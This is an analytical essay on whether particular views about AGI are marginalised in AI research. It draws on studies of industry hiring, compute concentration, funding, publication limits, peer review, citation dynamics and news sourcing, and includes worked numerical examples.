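Companies hired 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. In the life sciences, the share was between 30 and 40 per cent over the same period. Companies also hired AI professors away from American computer science departments at eight times the 2006 rate.

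More recent figures on where new PhDs go are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and that they went into academia rather than industry. The claim about academia probably applies only to the increase, not to every graduate. The Computing Research Association found that industry was still the top destination in 2025 for new PhDs in all fields of computing, and that its share had grown from about 60 per cent.

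A gap in views between companies and universities is weak evidence that either turns dissenters away, because graduates' own choices can produce such a gap. A graduate may join a company for the pay, for the computers, or because she expects AGI and wants to help build it. Suppose 40 per cent of new PhDs expect AGI soon, and 80 per cent of them join companies, compared with 60 per cent of the other graduates. Companies then hire 68 per cent of the year's graduates, close to the real figure for 2020. People who expect AGI soon make up 47 per cent of the companies' recruits but only 25 per cent of the remaining graduates, even though no employer chose people by their views.

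Companies' lead over academia is larger in computing power than in people. Brookings reports that in 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics chips on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Non-military U.S. federal agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

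Companies built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. By 2023 they had built all ten of the largest, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). Their share of notable models in 2025 was over 90 per cent, according to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford's 2026 survey. The summary also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as the size of the training data for several of their most expensive systems. A professor who wants to forecast AGI therefore has less information than an engineer at one of these companies. A journalist may have a good reason to prefer quoting the engineer, whatever either person's opinion, although the engineer probably also owns shares in the company.

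University researchers still write most AI papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to identify authors' employers from AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. Their collection grew from 12,520 papers in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Among the papers they could classify, the share with at least one company author fell from 38 to 35 per cent. They could not classify 16,462 of the papers from 2025, but when they checked 50 of these by hand, 62 per cent were purely academic.

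Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of joint papers with the number expected if people chose co-authors at random. If a quarter of all authors worked for companies, for example, 68 per cent of four-author papers would include people from both groups. The actual number was well below the random level in every large subfield. Random choice is a demanding standard, because people in any profession mostly write with colleagues who work nearby. Some separation may even be useful, since it should make the two groups' errors less correlated.

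### Has AI research become narrower?

LeCun and Marcus complain about methods as well as employers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether researchers were crowding into fewer topics. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints and used a program that finds words that tend to occur together to sort the papers' contents into topics. After discarding generic topics they had more than 550 left. One of their measures of diversity, called Rao–Stirling, multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by how different the two topics are, and adds up the results:

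D = Σ sᵢsⱼdᵢⱼ

For two topics at a distance of 1, with papers split evenly between them, D is 0.5. If 90 per cent of the papers are on one topic, D falls to 0.18.

The diversity of AI research rose after 2012, as researchers tried deep learning on new problems, and levelled off from about 2017. On some measures it may then have started to fall, but as of 2020 the evidence for a decline was thin.

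Klinger and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 papers and found that those with company authors covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, while academics did relatively more on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. The difference was less clear between individual organisations. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of a comparison covering 188 organisations, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only five. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest, and so were MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

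Those four universities also collaborate a great deal with companies. Klinger and colleagues suspect that this helps spread the companies' interests, but they call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have shown causation. Companies may instead choose partners who already work on the same topics.

The concentration seems to have continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the range of topics in several sciences before and after 2022. It finds almost no change in physics and mathematics, but describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI. It also shows how easily such studies can mislead, since much of the apparent growth in similarity among health and life science papers disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

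Research on a topic can also grow while its share shrinks. Maganur and Kejriwal's collection grew 3.6-fold in four years, so a topic that lost half its share would still have had about 80 per cent more papers. Researchers who test language models to show that they cannot reason add as much to the concentration on language models as researchers who expect them to become AGI.

### Company money in universities

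Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. The lawyers who controlled much of the tobacco money rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, and looked for research that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Historians know this because lawsuits forced the industry to release its documents. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents for technology companies and don't accuse them of a plan. They argue that money can influence researchers even if nobody intends it to.

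"The Grey Hoodie Project" searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding it could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. It found too little information about the other 118, so the true figure for the four departments could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. When past jobs, internships and support during graduate school were also counted, 84 per cent of the professors with known histories had some tie to a large technology company.

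They were most worried about professors who had written on the ethics of AI. Of those with known funding, 58 per cent had received company money. This was the same share as among AI professors in general, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Of the 33 ethicists with known funding, 32 had some financial tie, but this broader measure counts a professor who once did a summer internship the same as one whose laboratory depends on company grants.

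None of this shows which way the money would bias forecasts of AGI. A company looking for investors might welcome claims that AGI is close, while one facing regulation might prefer academics who call such claims premature. Abdalla and Abdalla are mainly concerned that company-funded researchers will treat social problems as technical ones.

A later study covers more people but fewer kinds of support. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and checked whether the authors thanked any companies for funding. The share that did rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The true shares are probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to mention a funder and may not count free computing time as funding.

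Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. But they set a different bar for each group, equal to the group's h-index (the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each). The bar was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding. Median citations are a fairer comparison, at 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

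On average, company-funded papers received 2.6 times as many citations as other papers, so the tenth of papers that companies funded got about 22 per cent of the citations. This k of 2.6 is for a funding source, not a view. Some of the advantage comes from companies publishing useful software, such as PyTorch, that thousands of other researchers use and cite. Despite the study's warnings about insularity, citations in company-funded papers were less skewed towards their own group than those in the other two groups.

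### The hardware lottery

A method can also attract money because it suits the machines people already have. Hooker (2020), then working at Google, named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Research on neural networks clearly receives the most money and jobs. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics chips, which engineers designed for video games, do this fast because they carry out thousands of small calculations at once. A program that works through a long chain of if-then rules gains much less from these chips. Once neural networks did well on them, investors paid for more data and better chips, which improved the networks further.

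Hooker warned that pursuing unconventional ideas would get more expensive as manufacturers designed chips for particular methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It gives text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one word at a time, as an example of a method that might lose out.

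Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as a transformer to get the same result, but today's chips do those calculations at a tenth of the speed. The new method will take five times as long, so a sensible funder with a fixed budget will choose the transformer. She would make the same choice whether an AGI enthusiast or a sceptic proposed the new method, so her decision doesn't count as marginalisation under the comparison test.

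The hardware lottery doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse either. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have to account for the chips that will exist, and it is reasonable to expect more from methods that run well on them. But it would be a mistake to assume that an alternative cannot work just because nobody has tried it on suitable machines, as many researchers did with neural networks in the 1990s.

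### Money for other approaches

Investors now fund some alternatives to language models, so Marcus's remark that they leave no oxygen for anything else is no longer literally true. LeCun left Meta after it staked its strategy on language models, and his Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It is developing world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment, including the results of the system's own actions. Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to Dotson's *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026).

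*All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes other researchers who founded companies. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection, founded World Labs. Louis Castricato gave up his doctorate at Brown University after more than seven years of studying language models and started Overworld. He felt that fundamental research on language models was over and that "now it's just applications".

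These sums are tiny beside the trillions of dollars that O'Brien says investors are committing to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AMI and Odyssey together have raised $1.34 billion, less than a thousandth of $2 trillion. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports a smaller total, $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in the United States, and AMI's money would be about a third of one per cent of that. Much of the spending on language models pays for data centres that serve existing customers, so the gap in research spending is probably smaller than either comparison suggests.

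Whether the split is unreasonable depends largely on how quickly extra money stops helping. In the earlier example from Kitcher, 100 chemists worked on two methods, and r, the rate at which a method responds to effort, was 0.1. Putting 99 of them on one method then makes sense only if it is about 18,000 times as promising as the other. If r is 0.01, each method can absorb far more effort before returns fall off, and all 100 should work on the better method once it is 2.7 times as promising. People who believe in scaling think language models are like the second case, while LeCun thinks they have already reached the point where more effort is wasted. A funder who agrees with the believers in scaling can therefore spend nearly everything on language models without being prejudiced against LeCun.

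AMI is also a poor test of how investors treat sceptics, since few other sceptics have a Turing Award, as LeCun does. Investors may have backed him despite his opinion of language models, or without caring about it. World models have uses in robotics and video games, so someone could invest in Odyssey while expecting a language model to reach AGI by 2030. World models are also usually neural networks, so funding them does little for the hybrids that Marcus favours. Investors also had technical reasons for caution. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind his method but found that current versions were still brittle.

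### Philanthropy and AI safety

People who worry about catastrophe have also had wealthy supporters, and critics say this money has given one set of views about AI's risks an unfair advantage. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism and concern about human extinction helped create the field of AI safety research. It describes how members of the field develop and spread their ideas through forecasts of AI, research papers, prize competitions, and online communities that also give career advice.

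A single student could read a forecast of AGI on a web forum, ask the people there for career advice, write a paper on a problem they consider important and win a prize from a donor who agrees with them. The field can fill up with people like her without anyone turning away a critic, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

According to a talk summary from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), the field's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and its members have carried both into companies, universities and policy organisations. That is a reason to examine their claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Critics of the companies may also have moral convictions, colleagues who share them and salaries paid by a foundation.

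Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who feared extinction built their own intellectual world outside academia, escaping some of its baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. They may have had little choice, because when academics avoided speculating about the future, a young researcher who wanted to study loss of control over AI would have struggled to find a supervisor. So the early neglect these researchers complain of may have helped create the insularity that others now criticise.

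Donors can reasonably argue that a foundation that considers extinction the most important risk may spend its money on that, just as a cancer charity doesn't have to fund malaria research. They can also argue that companies had little reason to fund work that might slow them down. The comparison with a cancer charity is weaker when a foundation pays people to estimate the size of the risk, because its choice of forecasters can affect the estimate.

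The camps' funders are also less clearly divided than the criticism implies. Brookings discloses that the MIT project behind its figures on company dominance receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money. So a major backer of work on catastrophic risk has also supported research on the concentration of corporate power, which is closer to the concerns of Bender and the AI Now Institute.

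A public agency or a large foundation could test whether an applicant's view on AGI affects their chance of getting a grant. It could send reviewers the same proposals in two versions, one in which the applicant says AGI is likely within ten years and one in which the applicant doubts it. If expressing doubt cut the success rate from 30 to 20 per cent, about 300 reviews of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. A second pair of versions could test the effect of expressing fear of catastrophe. The experiment would still miss researchers who never apply because they expect to be refused.

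## What gets published

Researchers with funding and a job still need readers. AI researchers usually post a paper on arXiv, Cornell University's free preprint server, and submit it to a conference, where a few other researchers score it anonymously. Readers may find and cite the preprint months before the conference decides. An author who works for a company generally needs its permission to post or submit a paper.

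An unpopular view could lose ground at each step, and small losses multiply. Suppose papers expressing it have 80 per cent of the usual chance of getting company approval, and the same disadvantage in getting onto the server, passing review and attracting citations. After four steps, k is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A view held by 30 per cent of researchers would account for only 15 per cent of what readers see, though nobody at any one step would have noticed much unfairness.

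### What companies hold back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries a long extract. Seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 work on transformers, the basis of today's language models. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

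Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that a competitor could exploit and results that made Gemini, Google's main model, look bad. Outsiders who don't hear about new techniques will underestimate how advanced AI is and may expect AGI too late, but if they don't hear about Gemini's poor results, they may expect it too early. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Gemini's reputation can't explain that decision, and readers missed evidence about both companies' products.

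Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine learning systems, left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. Carlini (2025) writes in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default. He also doubted that full AGI would arrive within two or three years, but he didn't link this to his trouble publishing. As with Google's handling of "Stochastic Parrots", the trouble seems to have been about what research might reveal, so it could also have affected an author who expected AGI next year. Carlini moved to Anthropic, which promised to let him publish, though he admits that he may have received special treatment.

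The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) points out that other laboratories might get more attention if DeepMind publishes less. Academics would then make up a larger share of the voices heard, even if interest in their opinions had not grown.

### A new rule for position papers

A position paper argues for an opinion instead of reporting new results. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. It also quotes the reason for the change, which was that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to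 write". 404 Media quotes a complaint that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

The rule applies equally to an essay that predicts AGI by 2030 and one that calls AGI meaningless. But it restricts arguments more than experiments. A company with a new model can post its test scores at once, because they are new results. Bender's objection to the idea of AGI is an argument, and so is much of the case that a very capable system would try to seize control. Anyone making either argument must now wait for a conference or journal to accept the paper, or settle for a blog.

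This makes it more important which conferences accept position papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced a track for them in 2024, and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) followed in 2025. Papers in these tracks don't have to present a better algorithm to be accepted, but their reviewers come from the same community as the reviewers of other papers.

### An attack on AGI at a leading conference

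*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), an ICML position paper, argues that the field should pursue many specific goals instead of a single distant one. Its sixteen authors include two Google employees and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. For example, people who use the term may seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and luck or money can make a goal popular without good scientific reasons.

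Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a trap they call "normalized exclusion", which has three parts. Promoters of AGI promise systems that will serve everybody, but most of the people affected have no say in the research. AI researchers claim to be building systems that match human intelligence, but they ignore long debates in psychology and cognitive science about what intelligence is. And pursuing AGI takes computing power that few organisations outside the largest companies can afford. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that companies use preprints to make their work look scientific without submitting it to the usual checks. The arXiv rule introduced a few months later restricted opinion pieces, so it didn't address this practice.

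They give plenty of evidence that AI research excludes people, but much less evidence that talk of AGI is to blame. Their examples include software that mistook Black people for gorillas and programs for predictive policing, neither of which had much to do with AGI. They don't compare projects that aim at AGI with equally large projects that don't, which they would need to do to show that AGI makes exclusion worse. A large language model costs the same to train whether or not its makers are aiming for AGI, so the cost of computers would shut out most universities even if OpenAI had never used the term.

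The complaint also differs from marginalisation in the sense used here. If an AI laboratory never consults a psychologist, the reason is usually her profession, and the laboratory may not know her views on AGI. Her absence could still make forecasts worse, because her errors would probably differ from an engineer's.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps. They still reject this solution, mainly because they prefer many goals, and people want AGI as a goal for the sake of a single unifying vision. This is a dispute about what the field should aim for, so someone could agree with them entirely and still expect companies to build AGI by 2030.

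The reviewers at ICML evidently considered criticism of AGI publishable, but one accepted paper doesn't show how many similar ones they rejected.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar work

Reviewers' bias is hard to measure because nobody knows how good the rejected work was. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, partly avoided this problem by redesigning a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

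Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones did. Very novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's combinations of medical keywords had never appeared in earlier research. A little novelty raised the score, and only the most novel fifth of proposals clearly scored lower.

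A one-point penalty would cut a proposal's chances of funding from one in four to about one in seven, if scores follow a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 2.6 points and the funder accepts the top quarter. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research that found scientists abandon a third to a half of the projects that funders reject.

The finding about novelty is less secure than the one about expertise. Random assignment makes it reasonable to say that expertise caused the harsher scores, but novelty can't be randomly assigned. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the topic, the author's publication record and other features, using the 689 scores for which they had the data. Without these adjustments, the estimated penalty was about nine tenths smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse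 on average.

Reviewers for AI conferences judge finished papers, whose results leave them less to guess at than a proposal would. Dissent also isn't necessarily novel. People doubted that machines could think before Dreyfus did, and a sceptic who tests a well-known model on a familiar task is using an ordinary method. A penalty for novelty would be more likely to affect LeCun's or Marcus's alternatives to language models, or a new method for controlling superintelligence. Reviewers' harshness towards work in their own specialty may even help outsiders, because specialists in language models would be hardest on papers about language models, including enthusiastic ones.

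Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests. They think specialists notice more flaws, and that people misjudge ideas from outside the established way of thinking. If so, hiding authors' names won't solve the problem.

Ehud Reiter gives more direct testimony about AI. He has worked on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, since before 1990. In *I am worried by NLP research culture*, Reiter (2026) says he has seen senior researchers recommend rejecting a paper purely because it did not use neural models. Other reviewers flagged such papers as "out-of-scope" for the field's shared reviewing system. PhD students told him they had dropped promising non-neural methods because it was so hard to publish them. He blames a culture in which people need a certain number of conference papers to finish a doctorate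 or win promotion.

If Reiter describes these reviews correctly, they pass the cause test, because the reviewers gave the method as their reason. They also reverse the situation in 2000, when neural networks were unfashionable. Reiter thinks the NLP community has always followed trends, but that the problem has become worse. However, he gives no rejection rates, and outrageous reviews are easier to remember than fair ones. A reviewer can also prefer neural models without holding a particular view on AGI.

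Neither Reiter nor Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare acceptance rates for papers that express different views on AGI, which would be a much better test. Someone could start with ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and compare the scores of pessimistic and optimistic papers that test language models in similar ways. About 250 papers of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference between acceptance rates of 25 and 15 per cent.

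### Citations and famous scientists

Published papers compete for attention, and Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that new ideas do worse in large fields. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table gives their estimates for a small field and a very large one.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
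|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1 per cent | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | 49% | 13% |

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers understand new papers by relating them to famous ones, so authors have to relate their work to those papers too. And when too many new ideas arrive at once, they crowd one another out before any can build a following. A paper in a large field therefore succeeds quickly or not at all, which presumably favours authors who already have an audience.

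AI was already among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data before the boom in language models, so the pattern should apply to it. They could not rule out other causes, but a subject's size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time. The pattern doesn't favour one view of AGI, because a critic of language models cites the same famous papers as an enthusiast and so adds to those papers' lead. People who work on something else, as Marcus would like more researchers to do, have fewer famous papers to connect their work to.

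Prominent scientists may also discourage newcomers without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists survived. After a scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline.

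Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. The newcomers worked on mainstream topics and seldom overturned the subfield's accepted views, but they drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the star's work.

Few of the stars had been in a position to keep newcomers out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading scientist. They also found fewer newcomers where the star's close collaborators had influence over funding or journals, but this is only a correlation.

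They warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Biomedical researchers mostly work in small, fairly independent subfields, whereas the most advanced AI systems come from a few very expensive projects. If a famous AI scientist died, newcomers would still lack the computing power to build such systems. AI's most famous scientists also disagree with one another, so students can cite LeCun if they doubt language models, or Hinton or Bengio if they fear an AI takeover.

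### A sceptical paper that everyone read

In June 2025, researchers at Apple posted *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of steps before they answer. The researchers compared these models with their ordinary counterparts on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

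One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) describes the attention Apple's paper drew. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes an entrepreneur, Ruben Hassid, who said Apple had proved that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". That claim went well beyond the results, since the models had solved many of the puzzles.

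Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen wrote *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, to which he gave most of the credit. They argued that the models had failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was too long for the models to write out, and that researchers should check that a puzzle has a solution before marking a model down for not solving it. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, praised the study's rigour, but they too blamed the failures on how Apple had set up the test.

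By 15 June the programmer Simon Willison had linked to an article that rebutted seven of the replies to Apple's reasoning paper. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) thought the study was a more thorough version of the trick questions people often use to expose language models' failings. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the objections nitpicking and Apple's findings "basically correct".

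Thousands of people discussed the paper before any conference had judged it, and its critics mostly argued about the experiment. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field ignores sceptical results. But Apple is famous, and because it was testing other firms' models, it had less to lose by publishing than DeepMind would have with a similar study of Gemini. Marcus pointed out that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had discussed a comparable result in April. That result probably got less attention, perhaps because it didn't come from Apple.

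The result was also a poor predictor of what came next. Anyone who believed Hassid's version in June would have been badly surprised in July, when reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

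## Who is quoted in the news

Few people outside the field read papers like Apple's. They learn about AI from journalists, who decide which experts to call and whose answers to print. Several teams have counted the experts quoted in the news since 2018. Almost all of these teams recorded where each expert worked, which is easy to look up, but hardly anyone has recorded the experts' views on AGI, which matter more for forecasts.

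### Counts from before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, and academia about half as many. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, with products ranging from running shoes to sex robots, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk. Reporters writing about a new product will naturally quote the company that makes it, so much of the imbalance probably came from the choice of subject and not from reporters preferring some experts to others.

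The coverage may still have affected expectations of AGI. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen recalls that his team thought British newspapers were leading readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve nearly any problem.

A year later, in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) looked only at academics. They searched coverage since 1980 in 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in each of Britain and the United States.

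| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with an industry affiliation, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of mentions for the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Share of mentions for the ten most cited scholars | 7.5% | 3.6% |

Across both countries, the 16 per cent of scholars with an industry affiliation received 64.8 per cent of the news mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the citations. By the formula for heard share, k was about 9. Brennen and colleagues found no significant relation between a scholar's citations and news mentions. Their statistical model, which controlled for factors such as career length, put the advantage of an industry affiliation even higher, at 35 times in Britain and 21 times in the United States, but they warned that these estimates were very uncertain.

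The uncertainty is partly due to how few people were involved. Twelve scholars accounted for 64 per cent of all the mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news. If two of the nine had stayed out of industry and each received the average coverage of the twelve, k would have been about 6.

With so few regular sources, luck can also distort the mix of opinions. Suppose 40 per cent of a field doubts that AGI is near, and journalists choose a dozen regular sources without regard to their views. There is a 23 per cent chance that three or fewer of the twelve will be doubters.

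In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) examined Canadian newspaper coverage of AI from 2012 to 2021. They found Yoshua Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times, and social scientists hardly appeared.

*Freezing out* (2023), by Dandurand and colleagues, draws on five major newspapers and on interviews with journalists. The title is their term for how a debate over a technology's merits cools until it no longer looks like a debate. They mainly blame routine, rather than anyone excluding critics. Journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and officials deal with one another in their ordinary work, and together they end up promoting the Canadian AI industry. One reporter asked Dandurand and colleagues who could be better to talk to about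 AI than "the one who is actually making it".

### Why reporters call the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed British technology journalists, who mostly gave practical reasons for their choice of sources. A reporter with a deadline in two hours wants someone who will answer the phone and say something usable. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may turn out to be dull. One journalist admitted that broadcasters find somebody with "a plausible manner" and stick with them for too long.

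Large companies also have press offices that few universities can match. One reporter estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly.

Some journalists also reuse quotes from other outlets. A tabloid reporter described rewriting information that someone else had gathered as "bridging the line with stealing". This habit can make one researcher far more prominent than another without good reason. Suppose two equally good researchers have each appeared in the news once, and every later journalist picks one of them with a probability equal to that person's share of past mentions. After many articles, there is an even chance that one of them will have more than three quarters of the mentions. Which one depends mostly on the first few picks.

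The fourth explanation is that fame may lead to an industry affiliation, as well as the other way round. Companies hire academics who are already famous, often letting them keep a university post. Brennen and colleagues could not separate the two effects, which would have required comparing each scholar's mentions before and after a company hired them.

None of these reasons is related to a researcher's view of AGI, so the counts don't meet the cause test for marginalisation. Readers could still get a skewed picture, because press offices promote their own companies' work and a confident prediction makes a better quote than an admission of uncertainty.

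### Where people work and what they think

The latest count of who gets quoted seems to be from early 2024. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March of that year. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in commercial technology, as did 61 per cent of those mentioned. Barakat's full study, *Selective Perspectives*, adds that only 6 per cent of the people quoted came from civil society organisations. The newspaper covered Musk and Sam Altman most.

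Barakat also noticed that several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Articles tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. Readers who see this often may assume that people who express doubt know less.

Whether 67 per cent is too high depends on the comparison. It is close to the share of new AI PhDs who joined companies in 2020, but academics still write most AI papers. Some of the articles also had to be about companies. One of Barakat's examples is a report on a lawsuit by X, Musk's social network, against a group that had studied hate speech on it. The newspaper could hardly have left Musk out, but Barakat objects that the article moved on to his other lawsuits instead of discussing the growing restrictions on such research. Roth (2026), in *Corporate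 Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, similarly complains that reporters said Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI would "shape the future" but did not cover whose futures were at stake.

We can learn little from these studies about how often the press quotes sceptics, because affiliation is a poor guide to opinion. In 2019 Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google and Yann LeCun for Facebook. A count by employer would put them in the same category, although they now disagree about language models and the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger works for Anthropic but has said publicly that AI might kill everyone. In Canada, Dandurand and colleagues described Bengio as an advocate of AI with a stake in its success, but in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he is now among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe. Hawking, the leading critic in their count, had warned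 that AI could end the human race, so he was hardly a sceptic in Emily Bender's sense.

A large bias towards industry can therefore produce a much smaller bias towards a view. Suppose that 60 per cent of the industry-affiliated scholars in the 2019 study had expected AGI soon, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Scholars who held that view would have made up 35 per cent of the field and, given how often the news mentioned each group, received 49 per cent of the mentions. Industry affiliation had a ninefold advantage, but the view would have had an advantage of about 1.8. If the two groups had held the same opinions, the view would have had no advantage.

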